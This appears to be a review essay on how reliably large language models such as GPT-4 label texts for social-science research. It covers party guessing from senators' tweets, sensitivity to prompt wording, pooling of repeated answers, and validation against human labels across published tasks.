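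Törnberg concludes from cases like this that BERT and Naive Bayes associate words with parties, whereas GPT-4 appears to draw inferences from context and from what the tweet's author was trying to achieve. But the Down syndrome tweet is weak evidence for that. If Republican senators tweet about the condition more often than Democrats do, a word association would give the right answer without any inference about abortion. A more convincing example is a senator's complaint that Vice President Pence had held "a superspreader event" in Wisconsin, where hospitals were filling up, and that Trump had one planned for the next day. Both trained classifiers got this tweet wrong. It mentions Trump and Pence, as many Republican tweets do, and only its meaning makes clear that the author is a Democrat.

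GPT-4's explanation for its answer adds little, because the model generated it after producing the label "Republican" and could probably have generated an equally fluent argument for "Democrat" using the same reasoning as the experts. Törnberg accepts that such explanations may be after-the-fact rationalizations and replies that people also rationalize their decisions. That is a fair reply to anyone who trusts the experts' explanations more, but it does not show how GPT-4 reached its label. The accuracy figures do not depend on the explanations.

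### Famous tweets and ordinary users

Senators' tweets are public, and news articles often quote them with the senator's name and party. GPT-4's training data extended beyond November 2020, so contamination is a real possibility.

As a rough calculation, suppose GPT-4 got every guessable tweet right and half of the unguessable ones. Its accuracy of 93.4% would then mean that about 66 of the 500 tweets, or 13%, were unguessable. If the true share were 20%, even a perfect reader could expect to score only 90%, and a score much above that would suggest memory. Törnberg calls the share of nearly impossible messages "significant" but does not count them, so this calculation cannot show whether GPT-4 relied on memory.

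His supplement includes a similar test on randomly selected Twitter users, whose tweets are much less likely than the politicians' to have been quoted with a party label. According to the article, GPT-4 performed about as well on these users as on the politicians. But there is no public record of the users' parties, and the study's code repository, cssmodels, contains expert codings for their tweets instead. The check therefore relies on the human reference labels that the main study was designed to avoid.

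Tweets posted after GPT-4's training data ended offer a cleaner test. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, included such tweets by members of Congress and had models place each one on a political scale. For comparison, they averaged about 20 ratings per tweet from 597 people recruited on Prolific. Across all their tests, which also covered manifestos and senators' voting records, the best models' estimates correlated above 0.90 with the benchmarks. Models evidently do not need to have seen a political tweet to interpret it well. Memory may have added a few points to GPT-4's score on the senators, but it is unlikely to explain most of its lead.

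Ordinary people are much harder to classify than senators, even with a newer model. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 3,511 members of Debate.org who had stated their party. From a single argument, the model reached an F1 of only 0.647, where random guessing would give 0.5. Many of the arguments were about religion, music or sport, and people discussing such topics usually have less reason to make their party obvious than senators do shortly before an election. When the researchers used only arguments about politics and combined the model's most confident guesses for each person, F1 rose to about 0.75.

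Lee and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-4o was close to chance on the texts with its lowest confidence ratings and had an F1 above 0.8 on those with its highest. Törnberg's prompt forced a guess on every tweet, so this information was lost. A researcher who wants to infer the party of ordinary users would do better to keep the confident answers and leave the others unlabelled, although the remaining users would then be unusually open about their politics.

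### Eleven countries

For the international part of the study, Törnberg picked the countries in the database that held an election in the period covered and had enough tweets. He took the two largest parties in each and drew 250 tweets per party, or 100 in Sweden, New Zealand and Poland. Most tweets were in the local language, but he kept the prompt in English and changed only the country, parties and dates.

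GPT-4 was most accurate in the United States. It scored higher than both classifiers in all eleven countries, though its lead was not always statistically significant. Törnberg attributes the lower accuracy outside the United States mainly to politics, since parties in multi-party systems may use very similar wording. GPT-4 did worst in Sweden, where politicians on Twitter mostly write about personal matters. The language of the tweets alone cannot explain the pattern, because GPT-4 did better in Turkey and Poland than in the United Kingdom.

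This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since Turkey and Poland also have more than two parties. How differently the two largest parties talk probably matters more. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) builds on this idea and uses the party probabilities from a trained BERT model to measure how similar the parties' language is. If differences in language do matter more, a low score in Sweden reflects how Swedish politicians talk as much as GPT-4's skill, and the scores cannot be used to rank that skill across countries.

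The comparison with BERT has a separate weakness. Törnberg used bert-base-uncased, which was trained on English text and is therefore a poor starting point for Polish or Turkish. Better models existed. *Multi-aspect Multilingual and Cross-lingual Parliamentary Speech Analysis* (2022) had already used a BERT model trained on 104 languages to predict speakers' political wing. *Negativity Spreads Faster* (2022) used a multilingual model for parliamentarians' tweets, partly because some of them write in Welsh or Catalan rather than their country's main language.

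A multilingual BERT would probably have narrowed the gap in several countries, but it is less likely to have closed it everywhere. GPT-4 also beat Naive Bayes in every country, and Naive Bayes doesn't favor English because it learns its vocabulary entirely from the local training messages. The trained classifiers did especially badly in the United Kingdom, where an English model should have had no language disadvantage.

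High accuracy does not guarantee correct research findings. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reused 4,099 of Törnberg's tweets and estimated the risk of drawing a wrong statistical conclusion from GPT-4o's labels at 0.30.

### Facts and concepts

Researchers rarely need to guess a senator's party, because they can look it up. The task is useful as a test only if it resembles what annotators normally do. It differs in one important way, because annotators usually apply a definition to what a text expresses, while a senator's party is a fact about the author that the text may not contain.

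A researcher might want to know which party voices more support for people with disabilities. The Down syndrome tweet would be coded as supportive, whoever wrote it. The eight crowd workers who guessed the wrong party understood the tweet well enough to label it this way, and knowing about the politics of abortion would not have improved their labels.

Knowledge of party stereotypes can also bias a model's labels. One tweet in the test quotes a psalm, and GPT-4 and nine of the ten workers correctly guessed that its author was a Republican. Guessing from stereotypes works well when the question is about party. But if a model also infers the party when labelling something else, such as tone, and the inference affects the label, the researcher may find a difference between the parties that the model introduced.

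Törnberg argues that guessing a party takes interpretive skills that many annotation tasks share, such as recognizing an implicit reference or an author's intention, but that the results may not carry over to other tasks. Both points seem right. A model that could not infer why a Republican would avoid calling a Trump rally a superspreader event would annotate political text poorly. But Törnberg's prompt named two parties and gave no definitions, so the study could not test whether GPT-4 would follow a codebook that defines a category differently from everyday usage.

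## Whether ChatGPT gives the same label twice

When Törnberg made small changes to the wording of his instructions, GPT-4's guesses hardly changed, with an alpha of 0.982. In *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, Reiss (2023) made similar changes for a different task and got an average alpha of 0.43. He used GPT-3.5, as Gilardi and colleagues had. The gap comes partly from the model and partly from the task, and later studies help to separate the two.

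### Ten instructions for 234 websites

Reiss asked the model to classify website texts as news or not news. He drew 234 German texts at random from a set that people had labelled for an earlier study. He had converted whole pages to plain text, so the texts included menus, search boxes and newsletter links as well as articles. One text begins with the navigation menu of a magazine from the Swiss supermarket chain Migros, followed by an article about a woman whose garden is a popular meeting place in winter. Whether this counts as news depends on the researcher's definition.

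Reiss wrote ten instructions. The first stayed close to the codebook of the earlier study, and the other nine were much shorter but described the same basic task. A typical short instruction was to classify the text "on a scale ranging from 0 to 1", where 1 meant news and 0 meant not news. He combined each of the 234 texts with every instruction at temperatures of 0.25 and 1, and sent each combination ten times. This made 46,800 inputs, and the study cost him $152.

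This design let him change one thing at a time and measure how well the labels still agreed. He also tested pooling, which means sending the same request several times and keeping the most common answer.

| What differed between the two sets of labels | Alpha, single answers | Alpha, pooled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (temperature 0.25) | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |
| Nothing (temperature 1) | below 0.8 | 0.85 (five answers) |
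| Temperature, 0.25 or 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 (ten answers) |
| One word, "classify" or "rate" | 0.6 at most | 0.6 at most |
| Any two of the ten instructions | 0.24 to 0.70, mean 0.43 | |

At the low temperature, GPT-3.5 labeled texts consistently when the instruction and settings stayed the same. At temperature 1, the consistency of single answers fell below the usual threshold of 0.8. Changing the wording of the instruction had the largest effect, with an alpha of 0.43. If the labels split evenly between news and not news, that alpha means that two instructions led to different labels for more than a quarter of the texts. The share would be 15% for the most consistent pair of instructions and 38% for the least consistent.

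The study's design explains some of the low values. The long instruction contained rules that the short ones lacked, so it may have defined a slightly different category. The comparisons between instructions also included answers at temperature 1, which vary anyway. Neither point explains the result for "classify" and "rate". Those two instructions were otherwise identical, yet alpha stayed at or below 0.6 even after pooling. The word may have changed the task a little, since "rate" on a scale from 0 to 1 suggests degrees and "classify" suggests a choice. Reiss thinks a human coder would barely have noticed the difference, which is probably true, but he did not test it.

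Reiss's results are consistent with the 97% agreement that Gilardi and colleagues found between two runs at temperature 0.2. Gilardi and colleagues kept the prompt fixed, so the comparable figure from Reiss is the alpha above 0.9 for identical requests at temperature 0.25. They reported percent agreement rather than alpha, but with two equally common categories an alpha of 0.9 corresponds to 95% agreement.

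Reiss tested only one task, on messy texts, and he notes that shorter or cleaner English texts might get more consistent labels. He did not compare the model's labels with human ones, because the human coders had worked from screenshots of the websites. One of the ten instructions may therefore have produced excellent labels, but his data can't show which. He had no API access to GPT-4, but when he typed some of the least consistent prompts into the chat window, its labels were much more consistent, though not perfectly so.

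### What pooling can fix

Reiss recommends pooling at least three answers for each text. To see what this does, suppose a tweet is a borderline case that ChatGPT labels "negative" in 80% of runs and "neutral" in the other 20%. Two single runs agree if both give "negative" (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both give "neutral" (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which adds up to 68%. A majority of three runs is "negative" about 90% of the time, so two such majorities agree about 81% of the time. Agreement keeps rising with more runs:

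| Answers pooled | Majority gives the usual label | Two majorities agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 90% | 81% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| 11 | 99% | 98% |

Now suppose the tweet's correct label is neutral. A single run gets it right 20% of the time, a majority vote over three runs 10% of the time, and a majority vote over eleven runs 1% of the time. Pooling makes the model's usual answer more likely to be the final label, whether or not that answer is correct.

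The same arithmetic explains why pooling did so little for "classify" and "rate". Repeating each prompt reduces random noise but leaves the difference between the prompts. If a text gets the label "news" in 80% of runs with one word and in 20% with the other, single runs with the two words agree 32% of the time, but majorities of three agree only 19% of the time.

A researcher has to pool answers to differently worded instructions to average out the effect of wording. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 instructions with the same meaning, half formal and half conversational, for sorting 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a number or a place. Liu tested them on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, at temperature 0, and its accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the wording. The best instruction began by telling the model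 to examine the meaning of the question, and the worst began "If someone asks the following question".

On average, two of these wordings produced the same label for 71% of the questions. When Liu took the majority label across ten wordings, agreement rose to 95% and accuracy improved by about 9%. If Liu drew the groups of ten at random from the same 20 wordings, two groups shared five wordings on average, which would inflate the 95% somewhat. Liu also warns that voting can reinforce an error that most of the wordings share.

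### Prompts that ask for different things

Reiss and Liu tried to keep the meaning of the prompt constant. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) varied four choices that researchers make on purpose: whether to define the categories, whether to ask for a label or for a numerical score for each category, whether to ask for an explanation, and whether to make the prompt long or short. They ran the 16 resulting prompts on GPT-3.5 and two other 2023 models, Google's PaLM 2 and the small open model Falcon 7B, and collected 362,928 labels on four tasks.

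No prompt was best for every task. Definitions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on news frames from 53% to 68%, but made no difference when it judged whether a tweet supported or denied a rumor. Shorter prompts lowered its accuracy on toxic comments and raised it on the sentiment of movie reviews. The only choice that helped GPT-3.5 on all four tasks was asking for a label instead of scores. On the rumor task, for example, asking for scores cut accuracy from 70% to 53%.

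Asking for an explanation, which many researchers do to check the model's work, had the largest effect on the results a researcher would report. GPT-3.5 labelled 20% of the movie reviews as neutral when prompted only for a label or score, and 54% when also prompted for an explanation. Crowd workers had labelled 18% of them as neutral. Asking for an explanation also lowered accuracy from 46% to 36%.

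The 16 prompts also differed in how often the models followed them. PaLM 2 gave a usable answer to only about a fifth of the requests for news frames and refused most of the others. Atreja and colleagues excluded unusable answers when they computed accuracy, so PaLM 2's high accuracy of 76% with definitions in the prompt is based on fewer than 1% of the headlines.

### Which tasks are unstable

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) later ran a much broader test of wording in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, using twelve tasks from six datasets, including the senators' tweets. They ran each prompt 30 times on GPT-3.5 at temperature 0.1 and computed alpha across the runs. They then used a separate program to paraphrase the prompt, first closely and then more and more loosely, and computed alpha across the paraphrases.

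With a fixed prompt, GPT-3.5 gave repeatable labels on most of the twelve tasks. When the prompt was paraphrased, agreement on seven of the twelve soon fell below 0.8 or swung widely, even while the paraphrases stayed close to the original. Those seven included judging the tone of news articles and the stance of tweets towards Donald Trump, but not guessing a senator's party. Törnberg's 0.982 is therefore probably due partly to an easy question and partly to a better model.

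A label is unstable when the model assigns nearly the same probability to another label. If the probability of "news" is 0.95 for a text, a rewording that lowers it by a few points doesn't change the label. If it is 0.51, the same drop flips the label, even at temperature 0. Tiny differences in how the provider's processors do the arithmetic can flip it too. Vague categories and uninformative texts make these near-ties more common.

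Barrie and colleagues found two different problems behind their low scores. One task was to sort survey answers about the country's most important issue into numbered categories. Agreement rose sharply once the team removed replies that were not valid numbers, so the problem was mostly formatting. In another task, the model had to guess how a person had voted from a profile that left out their party and ideology, and rewording the prompt cannot supply that missing information. Removing badly formatted replies hardly helped, and GPT-4o mini was no steadier than GPT-3.5 on this task, although it was steadier on the other three of the four worst tasks.

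Liu suggests that labels are also more consistent when the model can rely on factual knowledge, which would fit the party guesses, but the evidence is thin. In Liu's factual task, the models rated the truthfulness of statements on a six-point scale, and two wordings produced exactly the same rating for only 46% to 71% of the statements. The labels look stable mainly when near misses count as partial agreement.

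### Models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models vary in how consistently they give the same answer. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports ten runs in which models answered two survey questions as if they were people with given profiles. At temperature 0.2, agreement across runs was almost perfect for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with alpha between 0.97 and 0.98. For GPT-5.4 mini, alpha was 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. The models were simulating respondents rather than labelling texts, but the results show that a new model can be less repeatable than GPT-3.5 was at a similar temperature.

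Lowering the temperature, which worked well for Reiss, is no longer always possible. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) had models grade the programming assignments of 23 students five times, and its GPT-5 models did not accept a temperature below 1. With the older GPT-4.1, which can run at temperature 0, 15 students got the same total in all five runs. With GPT-5, three did, and one student's total varied by five points.

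Other models let users set the temperature, but it makes little difference. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), two runs of DeepSeek-V4 Pro agreed with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.80 at every temperature tested from 0 to 1. The version tested writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a small difference early in the reasoning can lead to a different label. At a temperature of 1.5, the model could not produce valid output.

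Repeated runs can agree closely overall and still give some texts very different scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), GPT-5 rated the subjectivity of 1,000 texts three times. The runs correlated at about 0.98, but the scores of 146 texts differed by more than 10 points, and those of a short folk legend differed by 40. Such differences would hardly affect the collection's average score, but they could change which texts a researcher labels subjective when using a cut-off.

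Nakamura and colleagues had seven open models label the texts from 14 political science studies, repeating each request ten times at temperature 1, and counted how many texts got more than one label. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025, gave more than one label to 1% of the texts on which their three human coders agreed and 2% of the others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, from the same year, did so for 11% and 41%. Repeatability therefore varies far more by model than by release year, and a researcher has to measure it for the model they use.

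*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that even perfect agreement between runs generalizes only to the prompt and model that produced them. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also varied the prompt. They switched six components on and off, such as the definition of the concept, the classification rules and the request to reason step by step, which gave 64 versions. In the studies where the human coders agreed better, GPT-OSS-20B gave different labels under two randomly chosen versions for about 4% of the texts on which all three coders agreed and 17% of those on which they disagreed.

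That is far less than Reiss found for GPT-3.5, although dropping a definition is a bigger change than replacing "classify" with "rate". Most components made little difference to how well the labels matched the human ones. Explicit classification rules helped most, raising agreement by about 3 percentage points, so they are probably the best place for a researcher with limited time to start. Telling the model what role to play added about 1 point.

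The effect of wording can also shrink when the researcher needs only an average. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge whether 141 chatbot answers were safe, using several wordings, temperatures and repeats, and worked out how much each choice added to the uncertainty of the overall safety rate. The choice of model accounted for 43.8% of that uncertainty, and wording by itself for less than 0.5%. Repeats also added less than 0.5%, because random changes in the labels of single answers cancel out across the collection. But combinations of wording and model accounted for another 12.4%. A wording that made one model stricter could make another more lenient, so a prompt tested on one model may behave differently on another.

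### A protocol for measuring the variation

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) turn these findings into a procedure in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*. They write for business strategy researchers, but the procedure suits any text. They list five sources of variation: a vague concept, the prompt's wording and layout, the choice of model, the way a program extracts the label from the reply, and the way the researcher combines several replies.

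For a task with one label per text, Camuffo and colleagues ask for at least three prompt wordings and ten answers to each from one model, but would prefer three to five wordings, 20 answers to each, and two models from different families. The researcher takes the majority label within each wording, then across wordings, then across models. If the models agree poorly, with a kappa below 0.6, they recommend weighting the models by their estimated reliability, much as Zeyu He and colleagues did with crowd workers. They also want researchers to fix these rules in advance, so that nobody can try prompts until one gives the desired result.

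Their evidence for the size of the problem is less convincing than the procedure. They say that minor design choices shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points, but most of their tests ask the model to pick the better of the same two business descriptions. The 85-point shift came from telling the model to answer as an environmental activist or as the company's founder, which few researchers would call a minor change. Rewording the question without changing its meaning shifted the choice by up to 28 points, which is still a lot, but one pair of descriptions cannot show how often such shifts would occur in a collection where most texts are easy to label. In another test, GPT-5's average score for a comparison of two business plans rose from 55 to 65 when they set it to reason at greater length, so asking for more reasoning can still shift the results, as it did for Atreja and colleagues.

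The procedure could also become expensive. Three wordings with ten answers each make 30 labels per text, which in 2023 would have erased ChatGPT's whole cost advantage over crowd workers. But not every text needs all 30. Camuffo and colleagues use the repeated answers to measure the variation, and allow a single answer at temperature 0 for the final labels once the rules are fixed.

A small sample is usually enough to measure consistency. Barrie and colleagues spent about $158 on all their tests, and found that 2% of the data, costing about $3, would have shown the same basic pattern for most datasets. Messing's calculations suggest spending on different wordings and models before repeats. Using three wordings and three models, without repeats, would cut the standard error of the safety rate by 49% at nine times the cost of a single pass. Five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only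 another 5%, at 120 times the cost. More models do not always help. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers harmful posts about US elections, a majority vote of three models generally matched the crowd workers' labels better than single models did, but a vote of five did slightly worse.

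## GPT-4 on 27 labelling tasks from published studies

A model's accuracy on senators' tweets is a poor guide to how well it will recognize fear speech or records of targeted killings, so Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), at the University of Pennsylvania, tested GPT-4 on 27 labelling tasks from 11 articles in leading journals. They posted the results in June 2023 as *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, and Pangakis and Wolken (2025) published a revised version as *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. On the median task, GPT-4 gave the same label as the original coders for 85% of the texts. On a third of the tasks, however, it missed more than half of the positives, or more than half of its positive labels were wrong. The team concluded that researchers must check a model against human labels every time they give it a new task.

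The tasks came from political science, psychology and general science journals. For example, the original coders had decided whether a speech in Congress was for or against immigration, whether a sentence in a party manifesto was about the past, the present or the future, and whether a tweet criticized a scientific paper. Pangakis and colleagues turned each category into a yes-or-no question, so a study with three categories became three tasks.

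### Why the datasets came from behind passwords

Contamination can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model can correctly label 70% of tweets it has never seen, but has memorized the labels for a quarter of the test set. It will get that quarter right and 70% of the rest, for a score of 77.5%. A researcher who relies on that score will overestimate the model's accuracy on new tweets, which is still 70%.

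Earlier tests that covered many tasks used well-known public datasets, so contamination could have raised their scores. Pangakis and colleagues used only datasets that were password-protected or that the original researchers sent them. GPT-4 may have seen some of the texts, such as speeches in Congress, but it is very unlikely to have seen the labels.

Pangakis and Wolken suggest that GPT-4 may have done worse than in earlier studies because it could not have memorised the labels. They did not test this, and later evidence makes it less likely. In *GPT as a measurement tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) had OpenAI's models label more than 300 public datasets. The models were as accurate on datasets posted after their training data ended as on older ones, and small models, which can store far fewer facts, did nearly as well as large ones. Some of the newer datasets may have been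 online elsewhere earlier, and two of the three authors did the work at OpenAI, but contamination seems to be a smaller problem for ordinary labelling than Pangakis and Wolken feared.

A model may also have memorized facts about the people a text mentions, and passwords can't prevent that. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), models labelled texts that were identical except that they named either a public figure or a matched control. When the text contained no evidence for a label, models could still supply one from memory, and 98.6% of these unsupported labels were true of the public figure. Checking the labels against the facts would not reveal the error, but a researcher measuring how often senators express a view on abortion would be counting speeches that never mention it.

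### The four steps

The procedure starts with a codebook, which also serves as the prompt, so the human coders and the model work from the same definitions. Pangakis and colleagues used the original coders' instructions where they could get them, and otherwise the description in the article. The model then labels 250 texts that people have already labelled. The researcher reads the model's errors, clarifies the codebook and may add some of the misclassified texts as examples. Finally, the model labels 1,000 other texts with the revised prompt, and only these labels count towards the final score.

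The last step needs fresh texts because a researcher can fit a prompt too closely to the first 250. If GPT-4 mislabels a tweet and the researcher adds that tweet to the prompt with the correct label, GPT-4 will probably get it right next time, even if it is no better at labelling other tweets.

For a new project, the team recommends having at least two experts on the subject label between 250 and 1,250 randomly chosen texts, or many more if the category is very rare. If only 1% of texts are positive, a random sample of 250 will contain two or three positives, far too few to measure recall. The experts' time is the main expense. Labelling about 75,000 texts with GPT-4 cost the team less than $500.

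### Large differences between tasks

| GPT-4 on 27 tasks | Lowest | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.674 | 0.808 | 0.850 | 0.905 | 0.981 |
| Precision | 0.033 | 0.472 | 0.650 | 0.809 | 0.957 |
| Recall | 0.250 | 0.631 | 0.829 | 0.899 | 0.982 |
| F1 | 0.059 | 0.557 | 0.707 | 0.830 | 0.969 |

The accuracy figures look reassuring mainly because most of the categories are uncommon. F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. Precision and recall were both above 0.7 on eight tasks. At least one was below 0.5 on nine tasks, and both were on three of those. The lowest precision was 0.033, which means that about 29 of every 30 texts GPT-4 marked positive were false positives.

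GPT-4 could do well on one task and badly on another with the same collection of texts. Coders had labelled speeches in Congress by whether they were about immigration and whether their tone was favorable, hostile or neutral. GPT-4's F1 on these speeches was 0.811 on one task and 0.259 on another. A researcher who checked only one task could easily have misjudged how well GPT-4 did on the others.

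It is hard to predict which tasks GPT-4 will do badly on. It tended to do well when the task resembled summarizing, such as labelling whether manifesto sentences focus on the past, present or future. It did worse when it had to distinguish racial, religious and national identities, or infer the context of a conversation. But Pangakis and Wolken hesitate to generalize from this pattern. Neither the length of the texts nor their reading difficulty predicted F1. GPT-4 did poorly where the original coders had often disagreed, but strong agreement between coders did not guarantee that it would do well.

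Recall was higher than precision on 20 of the 27 tasks, which means that GPT-4 usually marked too many texts as positive. If 245 of 1,000 texts were positive, the median share in the study, GPT-4 with the median recall and precision would find 203 of them and wrongly mark about 109 other texts as positive. A researcher would then report that 31% of the texts are positive instead of 24.5%. This is only an illustration, because the medians come from different tasks, but errors like these would not cancel out in a larger sample.

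Pangakis and Wolken suggest using a model with high recall to screen the collection first, so that people read only the texts it marks. In the example, the readers would check 312 texts instead of 1,000 and could remove every false positive, but they would not find the 42 positives that GPT-4 missed.

### Revising the prompt and repeating the question

Revising the prompt raised accuracy and F1 modestly on most tasks, mainly because precision improved, but recall fell more often than it rose. The team measured these changes on the same 250 texts they had used for the revision, so the real gains were probably smaller. They made at most one round of changes, and more rounds might have helped. For a category such as hate speech, they suggest asking separately about threats, slurs and stereotypes. Changing the temperature made no clear difference on the seven tasks where they tried it.

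*Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), a later study of prompts, reports that performance depends on the combination of prompt, task and model, and recommends a separate validation test for each case. It also reports that sending several texts in one prompt costs less and usually works better than sending them one at a time, as Gilardi and colleagues did.

Reiss had repeated his requests to get steadier labels, but Pangakis and colleagues did so to find labels that might be wrong. They had GPT-4 label each text at least seven times at a temperature of 0.6 and computed a consistency score, the share of answers that match the most common one. If six of seven answers are "hate speech", the score is 0.86. About 85% of the texts had a perfect score, and GPT-4's labels for these were 19.4 percentage points more accurate than for the rest.

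The score is useful for finding borderline texts, but most of the errors are in texts with a perfect score. Combined with an average accuracy of 85.5%, the team's figures imply that GPT-4 was right on about 88% of the fully consistent texts and 69% of the others. Out of 1,000 texts, about 149 would have an imperfect score. GPT-4 would mislabel about 46 of these and about 99 of the other 851. If people reviewed all 149 and corrected every mistake, accuracy would rise to only about 90%, and about two thirds of the original errors would remain.

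Researchers can also ask newer models how confident they are. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, had 19 LLMs rate their confidence in each label from 0 to 100. For Claude Opus 5, stated confidence and accuracy differed by an average of about 7 points on the median task, which is close enough to be useful. For most of the other models, stated confidence was a much less reliable guide to errors.

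Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted label instead of writing text. It labelled all 7,977 texts for 21 cents. When they kept its confident labels and sent the remaining texts to Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy was almost the same as with Gemini alone, at 56% of the cost. But on one task, judging empathy in conversations between people supporting each other, Jev's confidence was at least 90% for about 78% of the texts, and only 38% of those labels were correct. Researchers could not have detected this overconfidence without human labels for comparison.

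### GPT-4 against BERT

A researcher who needs human labels anyway could use them to train a supervised classifier, so Pangakis and Wolken trained BERT classifiers for the same tasks. GPT-4 did better on 18 of the 27 tasks when BERT was trained on 250 labelled texts. When BERT was trained on 1,000, it did better on 10 of the 14 tasks that had enough labels.

In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) give the median scores for a set of 14 tasks:

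| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| BERT, 250 human labels | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| BERT, 1,000 human labels | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| BERT, 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

BERT trained on 250 texts is slightly more accurate than GPT-4 but finds only 30% of the positives. If 5% of the texts are positive, a training set of 250 contains about a dozen examples of the category, too few for BERT to learn much from. With 1,000 training texts, BERT has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-4. It misses more positives but produces fewer false positives.

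Törnberg had found the opposite, with GPT-4 performing much better than a BERT model trained on 10,000 messages. Knowledge of American politics helped with his task, and GPT-4 already had it, whereas BERT had to learn it from the training messages. The Pennsylvania tasks depended more on how particular researchers had defined their categories, which labelled examples convey well.

The bottom row of the table shows a cheaper way to label a very large collection. A BERT model trained on 1,000 of GPT-4's labels did about as well as GPT-4. Labelling the 6.2 million tweets in one of the original studies on four dimensions would have cost nearly $9,000 with GPT-4. A trained BERT model costs very little to run, but it reproduces GPT-4's errors across the whole collection.

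### The case for checking every task

GPT-4's performance varied widely, even on the same texts, and nothing Pangakis and colleagues could observe in advance reliably predicted it. Better prompts helped little, and consistent answers were often wrong. Researchers therefore need to check every task, because they can only learn how well the model does on it by comparing its labels with human ones. The team expects this to remain true of better models, because researchers will still write ambiguous instructions and study difficult concepts.

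The study's weakness is that it treats the published human labels as correct, so the coders' mistakes count against GPT-4. Many of these labels fall short of the study's own standard. It advises researchers to check models against labels from subject experts, and explicitly not from undergraduate assistants or crowd workers, but research assistants had supplied the labels for 11 of the 27 tasks and crowd workers for six. Gilardi and colleagues had just reported that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers, so a mismatch on those six tasks is weak evidence against GPT-4.

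Pangakis and Wolken defend the human labels by noting that they came from an expert or from more than one coder and had passed peer review at leading journals. Errors in the labels would also lower BERT's scores, so the comparison between BERT and GPT-4 should still be fair. Pangakis and Wolken also see reason to doubt that a model can label a category if people cannot label it well enough to provide a check.

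Peer review offers limited protection because reviewers usually judge the procedure and don't reread thousands of tweets. Many studies don't publish their codebooks, so Nakamura and colleagues had to reconstruct most of those they needed from the articles, using GPT-5.5 to draft them. The argument about BERT is weaker than it looks because BERT learned from the same coders who supplied the reference labels, so some of its lead with 1,000 texts may come from repeating their mistakes.

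The recommendation holds despite these objections, although the exact scores may not. When GPT-4 and the coders disagree about half of the positives, a researcher needs to know that before using either set of labels. The 2023 paper lists checking the quality of human labels as one use for a model.

### What newer models have changed

Newer models do better on most tasks, but their performance still varies widely from task to task. Ibrahim and Zaki reused 18 tasks on which Ziems and colleagues had tested GPT-4 in 2023. The best of their 19 models from 2025 and 2026 beat GPT-4's published score on 16 of them. The improvement is probably smaller than it appears, because some of GPT-4's published scores may be too low. For example, its F1 on a misinformation task with two possible answers was 0.27, although random guessing would give about 0.50. Many of its answers may have been in the wrong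 format.

The best F1 in 2026 was 0.93 for types of figurative language and 0.84 for misinformation, but only 0.31 for empathy, slightly worse than guessing. On 9 of the 17 tasks with comparable scores, the best LLM still scored lower than RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that Ziems and colleagues had trained on human labels. The gap was under 4 points on five of those nine tasks and about 40 points on empathy. Ibrahim and Zaki picked the best LLM for each task after seeing the results, which favors the LLMs. Contamination could also favor them, because all 18 datasets were public before the models came out.

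Scores on political science tasks have a similar spread. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) gives the best model's score on each of 34 tasks. GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of 0.95 on relevance in data from Gilardi and colleagues, where GPT-3.5 had struggled. The best F1 on stance in the same team's data was 0.57, from Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the models had memorized the team's labels, they should have done well on both tasks. The best F1 was 0.50 for classifying types of protest and ranged from 0.56 to 0.68 across four incivility datasets.

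Asirvatham and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the largest of these tests, which covered more than 1,000 yes-or-no tasks. Their best models had a median accuracy of 0.85, the same as GPT-4's on the 27 tasks, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. They argue that GPT is accurate across a wide range of tasks without validation or adjustment for each one. That is a fair description of the average task, but accuracy at the 10th percentile was only around 0.5. On roughly one task in ten, then, the labels matched the human ones about as often as a coin toss would, or less often. Some of those datasets may have bad human labels. A researcher with a single task still has to check GPT's accuracy on it, because average accuracy on other tasks doesn't show whether this one is an exception.

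### ContentBench

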